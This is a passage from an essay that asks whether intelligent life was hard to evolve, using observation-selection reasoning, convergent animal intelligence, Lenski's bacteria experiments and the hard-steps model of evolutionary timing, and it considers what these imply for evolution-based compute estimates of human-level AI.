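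But the argument is less convincing when there are many planets. Thomas also imagines David, who wants to test the Mediterranean diet and finds ten 100-year-olds who follow it. None of them has had a fatal heart attack, but this shows nothing about the diet. If he had instead chosen ten young people on the diet at random and all of them had reached 100, that would be good evidence. The Martians are like David in this second case, because they would have been watching the Earth even if intelligence had not evolved there. We may be more like David in the first case, because we could not have been on a planet where intelligence did not evolve. Jack's story has only one Earth, so he doesn't have to ask which of countless planets he should have expected to be on.

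Thomas's earlier paper shows even more clearly that ordinary reasoning about chance is not neutral. He proposes that your credence should match the known chances once you know exactly who and where you are. Someone in God's Coin Toss who learns that she is in room 7 should therefore give heads a probability of 1/2. Similarly, if she learns that either the coin landed heads and she is in room 7, or it landed tails and she is in room 700, she should think the two equally likely. Comparing all the possibilities this way shows that the 1,010 combinations of coin result and room (10 for heads and 1,000 for tails) must start with equal probability. Before she learns her room number, she should therefore give heads a probability of 10/1,010, or 1/101.

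SIA gives the same two answers, although Thomas doesn't assume SIA. This is probably the best argument for taking SIA's numbers seriously, because the rule about chance is modest and most people already follow it. But the rule concerns known chances, such as a coin's. We know of no coin toss that determined whether intelligence is hard to evolve, so applying the rule to our scenarios takes a further step. Thomas also acknowledges that philosophers dispute when we should match our beliefs to the chances. Conditioning on the evidence is good advice, but anyone who follows it still has to make the choice that divides SSA from SIA.

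### Evidence that survives the objection

Someone who accepts SIA hardly needs more evidence. For everyone else, it makes sense to look for facts that an evolved civilisation could have found to be different. This rules out anything that intelligence requires, because every civilisation will find that life began on its planet, and that complex cells and nervous systems evolved there if intelligence needs them. Shulman and Bostrom add that this selection effect might hide extraordinary luck in the layout of the Solar System, or even in the laws of physics.

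Abilities that evolved outside our own line of ancestors can be evidence of how easily intelligence evolves, since people could have evolved on a planet without octopuses that open jars. The dates at which our ancestors' innovations appeared can also be evidence, because a civilisation could have arisen much earlier in its planet's habitable life than ours did. Direct biological evidence would help too. If geneticists found that a crucial change in the brain required only a single common mutation, that would suggest the change wasn't hard to evolve, though we might still not know how hard the other changes were.

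Our existence doesn't guarantee progress in AI research, because people would still exist if their attempts to build AI had made no progress. But that progress can't support the premise that intelligence wasn't hard to evolve.

According to Shulman, the evolutionary evidence doesn't shift the odds by an extreme factor under SSA, so the conclusion still depends on what someone believed at the start. For example, evidence that is ten times as likely if intelligence is non-hard would raise a 10% credence in that view to just over half. Someone who started at one in a million would end up at about one in 100,000.

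## What the repeated evolution of clever animals shows

An octopus's ability to unscrew a jar is better evidence about how easily intelligence evolves than anything our own ancestors did. We could be here to ask the question even if octopuses had never become intelligent, but not if our ancestors hadn't.

Convergent evolution is the independent appearance of a similar trait in separate lineages. Moravec relied on it in 1976 without considering the selection effect. Shulman and Bostrom consider it one of the few kinds of evidence that still count under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), under which our own existence is not evidence about whether intelligence evolves easily.

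Suppose we compare two hypotheses about the flexible learning and tool use that octopuses and crows show. If such abilities are common, they evolve outside the civilisation's own ancestry on 90% of planets with civilisations. If they are rare, they do so on 1%. Someone who starts out only 10% confident that they are common then learns about the octopus:

probability of common = (0.1 × 0.9) ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 10/11

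One clever animal has raised 10% to about 91%.

Another clever animal could multiply the odds by 90 again, from 10 to 1 to 900 to 1, but only if its success was independent of the octopus's. If one lucky accident made both possible, the second case adds little evidence. Most of the dispute about convergent evolution is over whether such cases are independent.

We also have to leave our own lineage out when we look for trends in fossils. Lineweaver (2007), in *Paleontological Tests*, quotes Frank Drake, who ran the first radio search for alien civilisations, as saying that brains have grown steadily more capable in all kinds of animals. The usual evidence is the encephalisation quotient (EQ), which compares an animal's brain with the brain expected for its body weight. Lineweaver objects that we chose this trait because ours is extreme, and that plotting nose length would show a trend towards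 elephants. Without the human lineage, most groups on the EQ chart stay flat for 200 million years. The relevant cases are birds, dolphins, and the hoofed animals and carnivores, whose EQ did rise after they split from our lineage.

### Octopuses, birds and elephants

Suzana Herculano-Houzel and her collaborators produced most of the neuron counts for birds and mammals by turning brains into a uniform liquid and counting the cell nuclei in samples of it. The chimpanzee's total is extrapolated from other primates.

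| Animal | Last ancestor shared with humans | Neurons | Neurons in the cortex or its bird counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common octopus | 550 to 600 million years ago | 0.5 billion | no counterpart |
| Raven | about 320 million years ago | 2.2 billion | 1.2 billion |
| Blue-and-yellow macaw | about 320 million years ago | 3.1 billion | 1.9 billion |
| African elephant | about 100 million years ago | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
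| Chimpanzee | 6 to 7 million years ago | about 28 billion | about 7 billion |
| Human | | 86 billion | 16 billion |

Earthworms and nematodes also descend from the worm-like ancestor we share with the octopus. Most of an octopus's neurons are in its arms. In 2009 Julian Finn, Tom Tregenza and Mark Norman described octopuses in Indonesia that carried coconut shell halves across the sea floor and later assembled them into a shelter. This looks like more than a reflex, because the shells are awkward to carry and don't help the octopus until it needs shelter.

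In the most famous experiment on birds, a New Caledonian crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Researchers later found that wild crows of her species bend their stick tools too, so she may have been adapting a habit rather than inventing something. In 2017 Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath reported that ravens chose a tool they could use only later, after delays of up to 17 hours. Johan Lind then showed that a simulated animal with a fairly simple learning rule could produce similar results without planning. Alex, an African grey parrot, learned to count and identify objects.

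Shulman and Bostrom cite a review that ranks elephants with the great apes in tool use, number sense, empathy and the ability to recognise themselves in a mirror. The mirror result comes from very few animals. In the best-known test, one of three elephants repeatedly touched a mark on her head that she could see only in the mirror.

In Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025), the neuroscientist Onur Güntürkün asks how a bird with a 10-gram brain can do much the same as a chimpanzee with a 400-gram one. Part of the answer is that birds pack their neurons very densely. A raven's 14-gram brain has about as many neurons in its counterpart of the cortex as a capuchin monkey has in its cortex. Like brain size, the total number of neurons can be misleading, since about 98% of an elephant's neurons are in the cerebellum, which mainly coordinates movement.

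### Did bird and mammal circuits evolve separately?

Mammals do much of their thinking with the neocortex, a six-layered sheet. Birds have clusters of neurons instead, the largest of which form the dorsal ventricular ridge. Both structures develop from the pallium, a part of the embryonic brain that all vertebrates have. In the 1960s Harvey Karten found that the clusters in birds were wired much like a neocortex, and he concluded that birds and mammals had inherited the circuit from a common ancestor. Luis Puelles later found that the two structures grow from different parts of the pallium, and concluded that they had evolved independently.

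Three papers in *Science* in February 2025 addressed the question with newer methods. In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues studied a circuit with three stages: neurons that receive signals from the senses, neurons that combine them, and neurons that send the result elsewhere. They injected chick embryos with a chemical that marks newly made cells to see when each stage formed. They then compared the order with that in mice and geckos.

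The receiving neurons form first in the chick's ridge, but in the mouse other cortical neurons form before them. A single mouse stem cell can produce every kind of excitatory neuron in the circuit, whereas a chick needs at least two kinds of stem cell in different places. The team had earlier used the same method on the cerebellum and found that it develops in the same sequence in several species, so the method can detect an inherited programme where one exists.

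Rueda-Alaña and colleagues think convergence is a much more likely explanation than inheritance, but acknowledge that they can't rule inheritance out. An ancestor might have had the circuit, and its descendants might have changed how they build it. Geckos complicate the comparison because they build one circuit in the mouse's order and another in the chick's.

The other two papers suggest that bird and mammal brains inherited much in common. Bastienne Zaremba's team at Heidelberg reported in *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* that birds share most of their inhibitory neuron types, which damp activity, with mammals and reptiles, but that many excitatory types outside the hippocampal region have diverged. In *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, Nikolai Hecker, Niklas Kempynck and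 colleagues used deep learning to compare the stretches of DNA that control which genes are active in each cell type. They found close matches for inhibitory neurons and for cells that aren't neurons.

Experts still disagree about what the studies show. Quanta Magazine reports that Maria Tosches, who wrote a commentary on them for *Science*, thinks they vindicate Puelles, while Güntürkün thinks they fit Karten's view better. More recent papers haven't settled the matter. *Evolutionarily informed gene sets reveal conserved and lineage-modified transcriptional programs* describes the underlying cell populations as deeply conserved across vertebrates despite the different layouts. *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints* still treats how brain regions match between species as an open debate.

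The evolutionary argument depends less than the headlines suggest on whether birds and mammals evolved the same basic brain circuit separately. Their common ancestor was a small-brained, lizard-like animal, so the intelligence of crows evolved separately from that of apes either way. If Rueda-Alaña and colleagues are right, the basic circuit also evolved twice, and the two cases would be independent from an earlier stage. But they studied a sensory circuit in chicks and mice, and finding a similar one in both does not show that planning or tool use evolved twice.

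Tosches thinks there are only a few ways to build an intelligent vertebrate brain. The octopus shows that an intelligent brain can also have a layout unlike that of vertebrates.

### What the shared ancestor supplied

All these animals had a head start because their last common ancestor already had neurons. Even if neurons were extraordinarily hard to evolve, a worm that had them by chance could still have had clever descendants in several lineages. The ancestor may also have had some less visible advantage. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of eyes, which evolved along many lines but all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and share control genes, such as *PAX6*, that the common ancestor already had.

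Lineweaver takes this much further. He estimates that animals that evolved eyes separately had been independent for only about 12% of the history of life. The equivalent figure is about 15% for humans and octopuses, and 2% for humans and dolphins, which he says split 85 million years ago. For the rest of that history, each pair shared the same ancestors, which acquired the genetic tools that both inherited. He thinks these shared tools explain why large brains seem to have evolved convergently, so we can't extrapolate from that pattern to aliens, which would have had different tools.

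Convergence doesn't always need such a long shared history. *Evolution* (2010), which argues that evolution is fairly predictable, notes that bacteria and archaea independently evolved rotating flagella, the tails they swim with. Those two groups separated very early in the history of life. Lineweaver's point about brains still stands, though, because a flagellum isn't a brain.

The possibility that neurons were unlikely to evolve weakens the case for AI less than the case for intelligent aliens. Life on another planet would have to evolve its own neurons, but engineers already have computers and can study the neurons of living animals. They would have a problem only if real neurons do something important that nobody has noticed. Neurons may also have evolved twice. Comb jellies may have been the first living group to branch off from all other animals, and some biologists think they evolved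 neurons separately, though others disagree.

A hidden advantage is harder to rule out, and an experiment with bacteria shows that such advantages exist. In 1988 Richard Lenski started 12 identical populations of *E. coli* in a broth that contained a little glucose and plenty of citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't use when oxygen is present. After about 31,000 generations, one population evolved the ability to use it. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, noted that none of the others had done so after 30 years.

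Lenski's laboratory had frozen samples every 500 generations, so it could rerun evolution from different points. In *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) tested whether the ability to use citrate required an extremely rare mutation that could have happened at any time, or depended on earlier mutations in that population. They found no citrate users among 8.4 × 10^12 cells of the original ancestor, or among 9 × 10^12 cells descended from samples of the first 15,000 generations. Later samples produced citrate users significantly more often. National Geographic's *History restricts and guides the evolution of innovations* reports this pattern for all three sets of replays. By about generation 20,000, something had appeared that made the ability easier to evolve, more than 10,000 generations before the bacteria could use citrate.

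Anyone who looked only at descendants of the generation 20,000 bacteria would overestimate how easily *E. coli* evolves this ability. The ancestor of octopuses and people might have had a similar advantage.

We can also count the failures here, because Lenski would have reported the result whether one population succeeded or none did. One success in 12 is compatible with a true chance per population anywhere from about 0.2% to 38%, so success was far from certain but vastly more likely than one in 10^1000.

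The odds also depend heavily on the conditions. In 2016 Dustin Van Hofwegen, Carolyn Hovde and Scott Minnich selected directly for citrate use and obtained 46 separate strains with the ability, some within a dozen generations. In Lenski's flasks, other mutations were competing, and Leon and colleagues argue that the population had to keep its potential to use citrate until that competition eased. Engineers can choose what to select for, so an innovation that evolved in only one of Lenski's 12 populations may be routine for them.

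Some adaptations are less unusual. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion* (2024) reports that starving populations adapted in extremely similar ways, though whether a mutation helped often depended on earlier mutations. The repeatability of evolution varies by trait, and nobody has measured it for intelligence.

### Did the dinosaurs stand in the way?

Crows and elephants, like us, might owe their intelligence to the asteroid that killed most of the dinosaurs 66 million years ago. Some EQ charts show almost no increase during the age of the dinosaurs and a rapid one afterwards. *Necdin*, a review about a brain protein, gives the EQ of mammals from that age as about 0.25, compared with more than 7 for humans. If the dinosaurs had been blocking the evolution of intelligence, and humans could evolve only once they were gone, then every civilisation like ours would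 find that such a block had disappeared, and the clever birds and mammals around us would be a result of the same luck.

Recent fossil work partly supports this, but the increase wasn't immediate. *A Digital Endocranial Cast of the Early Paleocene (Puercan) ‘Archaic’ Mammal Onychodectes* uses the space inside a skull to reconstruct the brain of a mammal that lived soon after the extinction. Its neocortex was small compared with that of most living placental mammals. In 2022 Ornella Bertrand and colleagues compared many such skulls and found that mammals' brains at first became smaller relative to their bodies, because their bodies grew faster. Relative brain size rose only about 10 million years later, perhaps because mammals had by then filled the empty habitats and were competing more intensely.

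So the extinction may have made room for large brains, but it wasn't enough on its own. Dinosaurs didn't completely prevent large brains from evolving either, since troodontids, a group of small feathered dinosaurs, had brains about as large for their bodies as those of some living birds. Skulls are also limited as evidence because they rarely show how a brain's internal organisation changed, according to *Digitized endocasts and brains*, a 2025 analysis of 172 fossil and living specimens.

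If the suggestion is nevertheless right, crows and elephants don't show that intelligence is likely to evolve on a planet where nothing removes the dinosaurs. But they do show that, once the dinosaurs were gone, evolution reached a fairly high level of intelligence more than once. The luck would be in the timing of an asteroid impact, which has nothing to do with how hard brains are to design, and engineers don't face that obstacle. They might still need to avoid a similar trap, in which one successful type of candidate crowds out more promising ones.

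This objection also applies less to the octopus, because large dinosaurs on land are very unlikely to have held it back. But the same extinction also transformed the seas, and octopus brains leave almost no fossils, so nobody can check when they evolved to be larger.

### From a crow to a person

No other living species has reached the human level. The biologist Ernst Mayr, whom Lineweaver quotes, counted more than 28 major groups of animals and found intelligence only in our own, with a doubtful case in the group that includes octopuses. Lineweaver adds that dolphins have had large brains for about 20 million years without building a radio telescope. That may be more because they lack hands than because they lack intelligence, but elephants and crows can handle tools and haven't built one either.

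The brains of clever animals may work in a way that can't be extended much further. Shulman and Bostrom compare them to chess programs, which beat any person at chess but can't easily be adapted to other tasks. A crow's abilities are much more general than a chess program's, but very different methods can produce the same behaviour, as Lind's simulated ravens illustrate. If a crow's methods don't scale, the ease with which they evolved is little evidence that human-level AI is feasible.

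Lineweaver also argues that if human-like intelligence were useful, it should have evolved independently on separate continents. But the first species to evolve it may prevent others from doing so. Humans have caused mass extinctions and outlived every other human species. And if another species had evolved it earlier, its members would probably be the ones asking why no other species had.

A second species could therefore have joined us only in the 300,000 years or so since we appeared. If some other lineage reached the human level once every 100 million years on average, the chance of one doing so in that time would be about 0.3%. We should therefore expect to find no other such species even if human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily. Their absence is strong evidence only against the view that it evolves extremely easily. If another lineage reached that level every 100,000 years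 on average, there would be only a 5% chance of finding none.

Neanderthals are the closest thing to a second case of human-level intelligence. Their brains were as large as ours and seem to have grown partly after the two lineages split. But both lineages started from very similar ancestors, so Neanderthals are evidence only about the last few hundred thousand years of evolution. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024) questions whether human intelligence is so exceptional, since crows and other animals have some of its components.

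Shulman gives three possible explanations for the repeated evolution of clever animals. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve, the step from an animal like a chimpanzee or a crow to a person may be very hard, or the animals' worm-like common ancestor may by luck have had a nervous system that was unusually easy to extend. Convergent evolution doesn't show which explanation is right. It does make it unlikely that evolution needed extraordinary luck to get from the first nervous systems to animals like crows, elephants and octopuses, unless that luck was already in the ancestor's nervous system. It provides no evidence about the origin of neurons, and almost none about the last few million years of human evolution.

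Most of the computation in Cotra's estimate falls within the stretch of evolution that the clever animals cover. The years after our split from chimpanzees account for so little of it that an engineer who had evolved something like an ape and saved a copy could rerun those years 50,000 times before using as much computation as Cotra's total. Her bound would therefore hardly change if apes became people once in a few thousand attempts, but it would be useless if they did so once in 10^1000.

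## What the timing of evolution shows

The dates in our own evolutionary history, like the clever animals in other lineages, are still evidence despite the observation selection effect. Humans appeared about 4.5 billion years after the Earth formed, and the planet will probably stay habitable for only another billion years or so. In *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution* (1983), the physicist Brandon Carter argued from a coincidence of this kind that intelligence is rare.

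### Carter's coincidence

Carter compared three lengths of time. The available time is how long a planet like the Earth can support life, which he took to be the Sun's lifetime of about 10 billion years. The actual time is how long intelligent life took to appear here, about 5 billion years. The expected time is how long it would take on average if planets lasted forever. Nobody knows the expected time, but Carter thought that the other two differing by only a factor of two was evidence about it.

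If the expected time for intelligence to evolve were far shorter than the available time, we should find ourselves on a much younger Earth, since Carter could think of no reason for our arrival to have been greatly delayed. If the two times were about equal, that would be an odd coincidence. *Great filter hard step math explained intuitively* points out that astronomy and geology mostly determine how long a planet stays habitable, while things like mutations and the rate at which new species form determine how long an evolutionary step takes. The two could easily differ by many orders of magnitude.

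The remaining possibility is that intelligence takes far longer to evolve, on average, than the time available. Most planets with life then never produce it. On the few that do, it usually appears after a good part of the available time has passed, so the inhabitants will notice the same coincidence that Carter did.

The timing is strong evidence against a very short expected time for intelligence to evolve. If intelligence had a constant chance of evolving and took 100 million years on average, the chance of it taking 4.5 billion years or more would be less than one in 10^19. Shulman argues that if intelligence had arisen in the first 1% of the Earth's habitable period, we would have good evidence that it evolves easily, so its late arrival must count somewhat against that.

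Carter's preference for a very long time over a moderately long one is much less secure. Both fit the dates about equally well, so the choice between them depends on how plausible each was to begin with. His method also follows the Self-Sampling Assumption, and someone who accepts the Self-Indication Assumption would start with enormous odds in favour of easy evolution.

### Five locks in an hour

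Carter proposed that our ancestors had to get through one or more hard steps, which are evolutionary transitions expected to take longer than the planet stays habitable. In *Must Early Life Be Easy?*, Hanson (1998) worked out how a series of such steps would look to the survivors and used locks as an analogy to explain the result.

Suppose someone has one hour to open five locks by trial and error, and we hear about her only if she succeeds. On average, the locks take 36 seconds, 6 minutes, 1 hour, 10 hours and 100 hours to open. In one successful attempt, they took 18 seconds, 5 minutes, 15 minutes, 17 minutes and 19 minutes. The times for the two easy locks are close to their averages, but nobody could tell from the other three times that one lock normally takes a hundred times longer than another. Shulman and Bostrom add that even a lock with an average time of a million years would take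 about as long as these three in a successful attempt.

The mathematics is short. Suppose a step has a constant chance of happening each year and an expected time *τ* much longer than the window *T*. The chance that it happens within a time *t* is then about *t*/*τ*. For *n* steps we multiply these chances together, and divide by *n*! (the number of possible orders), because only one order is the right one:

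chance of finishing *n* steps by time *t* ≈ *t*^*n* ÷ (*n*! × *τ*₁ × *τ*₂ × … × *τ*_*n*)

So the chance grows as *t*^*n*. We only ever see planets that finished within the window, so we divide by the chance of finishing by *T*:

chance of having finished by *t*, given success by *T* = (*t*/*T*)^*n*

The expected times cancel out, so the dates of hard steps don't show how hard the steps were. On successful planets, the steps are distributed like *n* random moments in the window. They divide the window into *n* + 1 gaps, including the one after the last step, and each gap has the same average length, *T*/(*n* + 1).

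We can therefore estimate the number of hard steps from the time the Earth has left. The table is based on an assumed window of 5.6 billion years, of which 4.5 billion had passed when people appeared.

| Hard steps | Average time left over (billion years) | Chance of finishing as early as we did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.8 | 80% |
| 2 | 1.9 | 65% |
| 4 | 1.1 | 42% |
| 7 | 0.7 | 22% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 11% |
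| 20 | 0.3 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.006 | 1 in 10^95 |

For seven steps, (4.5/5.6)^7 is 0.216, which agrees with the 21% that Shulman and Bostrom report from Hanson's calculation. They treat seven as roughly the upper limit, though an outcome with a 22% chance would not be surprising. Four steps fit best. Carter originally estimated one or two because he thought the Earth had another 5 billion years. Newer estimates of the time left range from 1 to 1.9 billion years, and two or three steps would fit best if 1.9 billion is right.

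The result very firmly rules out the possibility that every small improvement on the way to the human brain was a fluke, which would have been bad for the prospects of AI. In that case there would have been hundreds or thousands of hard steps, and humans should have evolved just before the oceans boiled.

The model assumes that life never loses a hard step after completing it. But a large asteroid might wipe out every species that carried some innovation. Intelligent life would then tend to appear on planets where the steps happened quickly, and the true number of steps could be higher than we would estimate from the dates. Shulman and Bostrom think this makes little difference at plausible rates of catastrophe, because a longer history also gives life more chances to succeed.

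### The last six million years

The same reasoning limits how many hard steps can have been recent. Suppose the last one happened just before people appeared. The others should then lie scattered over the previous 4.5 billion years, and the chance that at least one of them fell within the last 6 million is:

1 − (1 − 6/4,500)^(*n* − 1)

This is 0.4% for four hard steps and 0.8% for seven. So probably at most one hard step has occurred since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. The limit is much weaker for longer periods.

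| Period before people appeared | Chance of a second hard step, if there were 4 in all | If there were 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Since the split from chimpanzees (6 million years) | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Since the first primates (70 million years) | 5% | 9% |
| Since the first nervous systems (600 million years) | 35% | 58% |

On timing alone, two hard steps since the first nervous systems would not be surprising. Clever animals also evolved in other lineages, which makes it less likely that reaching a crow's abilities required hard steps. For the change from ape to human, we have little evidence besides the dates, which are consistent with one hard step but probably not two.

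One hard step could be enough to defeat the evolutionary argument. The calculation limits the number of hard steps but not their difficulty, so a single step could have an expected time of 10 billion years or 10^1000 years.

If there was no hard step near the end of human evolution, engineers might get from AI with a mouse's abilities to AI with a person's without meeting a serious obstacle. Shulman notes that human-level AI might then follow mouse-level or chimpanzee-level AI with little warning. He also thinks early hard steps matter less for AI, unless one of them gave our worm-like ancestor a nervous system that was unusually easy to extend.

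Some kinds of luck do not show up in the dates. Suppose that nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but the first design to appear takes over and is nearly always a dead end. Shulman and Bostrom point out that very few planets would then produce intelligence, and the history of those few would look ordinary. Engineers could back out of such a dead end more easily than evolution can, as with other local optima.

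### Many dates instead of one

Carter used only the date when people appeared. In *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare* (2021), Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Michael Bonsall added the dates of earlier transitions, such as the origin of life and of complex cells. They began with priors meant to assume very little about how long each transition takes, then updated on the dates, allowing for the fact that we could only observe a history in which intelligent life evolved. They concluded that the expected transition times probably exceed the lifetime of the Earth, perhaps by many orders of magnitude.

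Inference's *A Lonely Universe*, an essay about the study, compares the transitions to a set of puzzles for crows, some easy and some nearly impossible, when nobody knows which are which. It summarizes the reasoning as "the faster a transition happened on Earth, the more probable it is elsewhere." This is right for slow transitions, but the locks show that speed is a poor guide when we hear only about successes. For example, Hanson concluded that the origin of life need not be as easy as many people infer from its early appearance on Earth. With four hard steps in 5.6 billion years, any particular one has a 20% chance of taking less than 300 million years.

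The phrase "many orders of magnitude" comes mostly from the prior, as a simplified version of the calculation shows. Suppose that one transition took a billion years in a window of 5 billion. Before looking at the date, we give equal probability to expected times of 10^6 years, 10^7 years and so on, up to 10^16. The date practically rules out everything below 10^9. It is about equally likely under all the larger values, because a step that succeeds within the window would do so at similar times whether it is hard or extremely hard. We are then 79% sure that the expected time is longer than the window. If our list had gone up to 10^100 years, we would be 98% sure from the same date.

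The dates therefore give a good reason to reject short expected times, but the rest of the conclusion depends on how plausible someone found extremely long expected times before considering the dates. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues acknowledge that a much more conservative prior would reverse their result. Evidence that a transition had happened several times would also reverse it, as would a model that explained the long delays without rare accidents.

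They also predicted that if there are several hard steps, something makes the planets of red dwarfs uninhabitable, which astronomers may be able to test. Red dwarfs are much smaller than the Sun, stay stable for far longer and, according to Shulman and Bostrom, make up about three-quarters of stars. A planet with ten times as long to complete four hard steps has up to 10,000 times the chance of completing them, so if red dwarfs' planets were habitable, it would be strange that we orbit a star like the Sun. Red dwarfs do produce violent flares that might strip away a planet's atmosphere, but astronomers haven't settled the question.

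### Waiting for oxygen

In 2025, the Earth scientists and astronomers Daniel Mills, Jennifer Macalady, Adam Frank and Jason Wright proposed a model without rare accidents in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, published in *Science Advances*. They returned to Carter's remark that he could think of no reason for a long delay. Geologists can think of several reasons, one of which is that for most of the Earth's history, the air contained too little oxygen for people to breathe.

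Mills and colleagues examined the five transitions most often proposed as hard steps: the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells with a nucleus, animals, and humans. The last three need oxygen, which was almost absent from the air until 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago.

| Transition | Oxygen needed, compared with today's air | When the air first reliably had it |
|---|---|---|
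| Complex cells | 0.001% to 0.4% | about 2.2 billion years ago, perhaps earlier |
| Animals | 0.1% to 1%, but disputed | after about 2.2 billion years ago; estimates vary widely |
| People | 53% to 59% | 400 to 420 million years ago |
| Industry based on fire | 88% | 400 to 420 million years ago |

The figure for people is based on the highest places where anyone lives permanently. On these numbers, the Earth has been fit for people for only the last 9% of its history. A lack of oxygen can't have delayed the two earlier transitions, but other conditions may have. Life may not have been able to start until oceans formed and the heaviest meteorite impacts stopped. Some evidence suggests that the seas were later hotter than 70°C, about the upper limit for oxygen-producing bacteria, though many climate models indicate that they were much cooler.

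Each of the five transitions seems to have happened only once, which supporters of hard steps can cite as a sign that they were improbable. Mills and colleagues give two other explanations. One is that a transition may have happened several times, but most of the evidence has vanished. Geerat Vermeij found in 2006 that apparently unique innovations are mostly very old, while many groups that have recently evolved a common innovation contain five species or fewer. Groups that small can easily die out without leaving a trace.

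The ancestor of plants and algae acquired the ability to photosynthesise by absorbing a bacterium more than a billion years ago, and biologists long regarded this as a unique event. But an amoeba called *Paulinella* absorbed a different bacterium about 100 million years ago and now photosynthesises too. Only three such species are known, compared with about half a million species of land plants. If *Paulinella* had lived a billion years earlier and died out, we would know nothing about it.

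The other explanation is that the first success may prevent later ones, as people may have prevented a second human-level species. It can also prevent them by changing the planet, as photosynthesis did when it filled the air with oxygen and destroyed the conditions in which life began.

Both explanations are plausible, though the evidence is much better for some transitions than for others. Even if a second origin of life could have vanished, there may never have been one. Mills and colleagues claim only to have produced a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not to have disproved it.

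They concede that the dates look good for the hard-steps model. The gaps between the five transitions average 0.84 billion years, and the longest is only two or three times the shortest. But the gaps are more even than the model predicts. It makes them equal only on average, and individual gaps should vary widely, with a standard deviation of around 85% of the mean for five steps. The observed figure is between about 25% and 50%. With so few gaps this could be chance, and some writers have used even spacing to decide which transitions count as hard.

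### Does the coincidence come back?

Carter could still ask why oxygen took about as long to build up in the air as the Sun takes to make the Earth uninhabitable. If the first process depends on a planet's chemistry and the second on its star, we have replaced one coincidence with another. People would not evolve on planets where oxygen builds up too slowly, so we might exist because it built up unusually quickly on Earth.

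Mills and colleagues partly anticipate this. They argue that once photosynthesis had evolved, the rise of oxygen may have been only a matter of time, but they accept that nobody knows whether the Earth was fast, slow or typical. If the rise was unlikely, the hard steps would be geological instead of biological. That would be good news for AI, since engineers wouldn't have to repeat those steps to build it.

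Evolution may also have involved both long delays and hard steps. Shulman and Bostrom had already noted that a built-in delay, such as waiting for oxygen, tightens the limit on the number of hard steps because it leaves less time for them. If humans became possible 400 million years ago and will remain possible for another 1.1 billion years, the window is 1.5 billion years long, and we appeared about 27% of the way through it. If one hard step had to occur in that window, it would be finished this early in 27% of the cases where it was finished in time. For two hard steps the figure is 7%, and for three it is 2%. The oxygen record therefore makes several late hard steps less likely, but is compatible with one.

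Other planets should eventually provide a better test. If the origin of life is a hard step, astronomers should find very few atmospheres that life has altered. If life starts easily but photosynthesis is hard, they should find many atmospheres like that of the early Earth, which Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar exploration, describes as low in oxygen and rich in methane and carbon dioxide. If there are no hard steps, oxygen-rich air and signs of technology should both be common on Earth-like planets that are old enough. Nobody has yet confirmed signs of life on another planet. On Earth, Mills and colleagues want biologists to look for evidence that transitions which seem to have happened only once also happened in lineages that have since been lost. They also want more exact work on what conditions each transition needs and when Earth first met them.

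If they are right, much of life's 4-billion-year history reflects how long the planet took to become suitable, and very little reflects how long evolution had to search. The length of that history would then not show that intelligence is extremely hard to find. Totals that include bacteria would also mostly count computation done before the planet was suitable. Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP would hardly change, since it starts with the first neurons, 600 million years ago. Counting only the last 400 million years would reduce it by a third at most.

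But oxygen levels can explain only why an innovation didn't happen earlier. Mills and colleagues acknowledge that a suitable environment removes an obstacle but doesn't explain how the innovation came about. Breathable air had existed for about 400 million years before humans evolved, so something else must explain that delay.

### Erdil's correction for luck

Ege Erdil tried to estimate how much extra computation a rerun of evolution would need if the original run was lucky. Ahuja and Schmidt report his estimate as up to six orders of magnitude, which would raise Cotra's total from 10^41 to as much as 10^47 FLOP.

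The estimate starts from a model Hanson later built to explain why we see no aliens. In its median scenario, a civilisation that expands through space arises on about one planet in 10^20. An engineer who copied this process literally would have to simulate 10^20 planets, but running one simulation for longer is far more efficient when there are several hard steps.

If six locks each take 100 hours on average to open, someone with only one hour has roughly a one in 700 trillion chance of opening them all. If she fails, the next person must start again from the first lock. Someone with no time limit needs about 600 hours, because each lock she opens stays open.

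The chance of success grows as *t*^*n*, so running the search *x* times as long multiplies it by *x*^*n*. To raise a chance of one in 10^20 to near certainty, we need *x*^*n* = 10^20, which gives:

*x* = 10^(20/*n*)

| Hard steps | How many times longer the search must run | Cotra's total after the correction (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^20 | 10^61 |
| 2 | 10^10 | 10^51 |
| 3 | 5 million | 5 × 10^47 |
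| 6 | 2,000 | 2 × 10^44 |
| 12 | 46 | 5 × 10^42 |

Hanson estimates that there were about six hard steps, with a plausible range of 3 to 12. Three steps give a correction of 6.7 orders of magnitude, which is probably where "up to six" comes from. More hard steps mean a smaller correction, because the same overall improbability is divided among more of them.

The correction could be too large, because the figure of one in 10^20 covers the whole path from a lifeless planet to a civilisation that spreads between the stars. Engineers don't have to repeat the origin of life, and a species can be as intelligent as we are without leaving its planet.

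The estimate could also be far too small, because the formula works only if the steps are about equally hard. Suppose five of the six locks take 10 hours each and the last takes 10 million. The chance of opening them all in an hour is almost the same as before, but the person who stays now needs 10 million hours instead of 600. For a given amount of luck, equal steps require the shortest search, so 10^(20/*n*) is closer to a minimum than an upper limit. We can't use the dates to check whether the steps were equal, since the expected times cancelled out of the calculation.

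### Is a recent ability an easy one?

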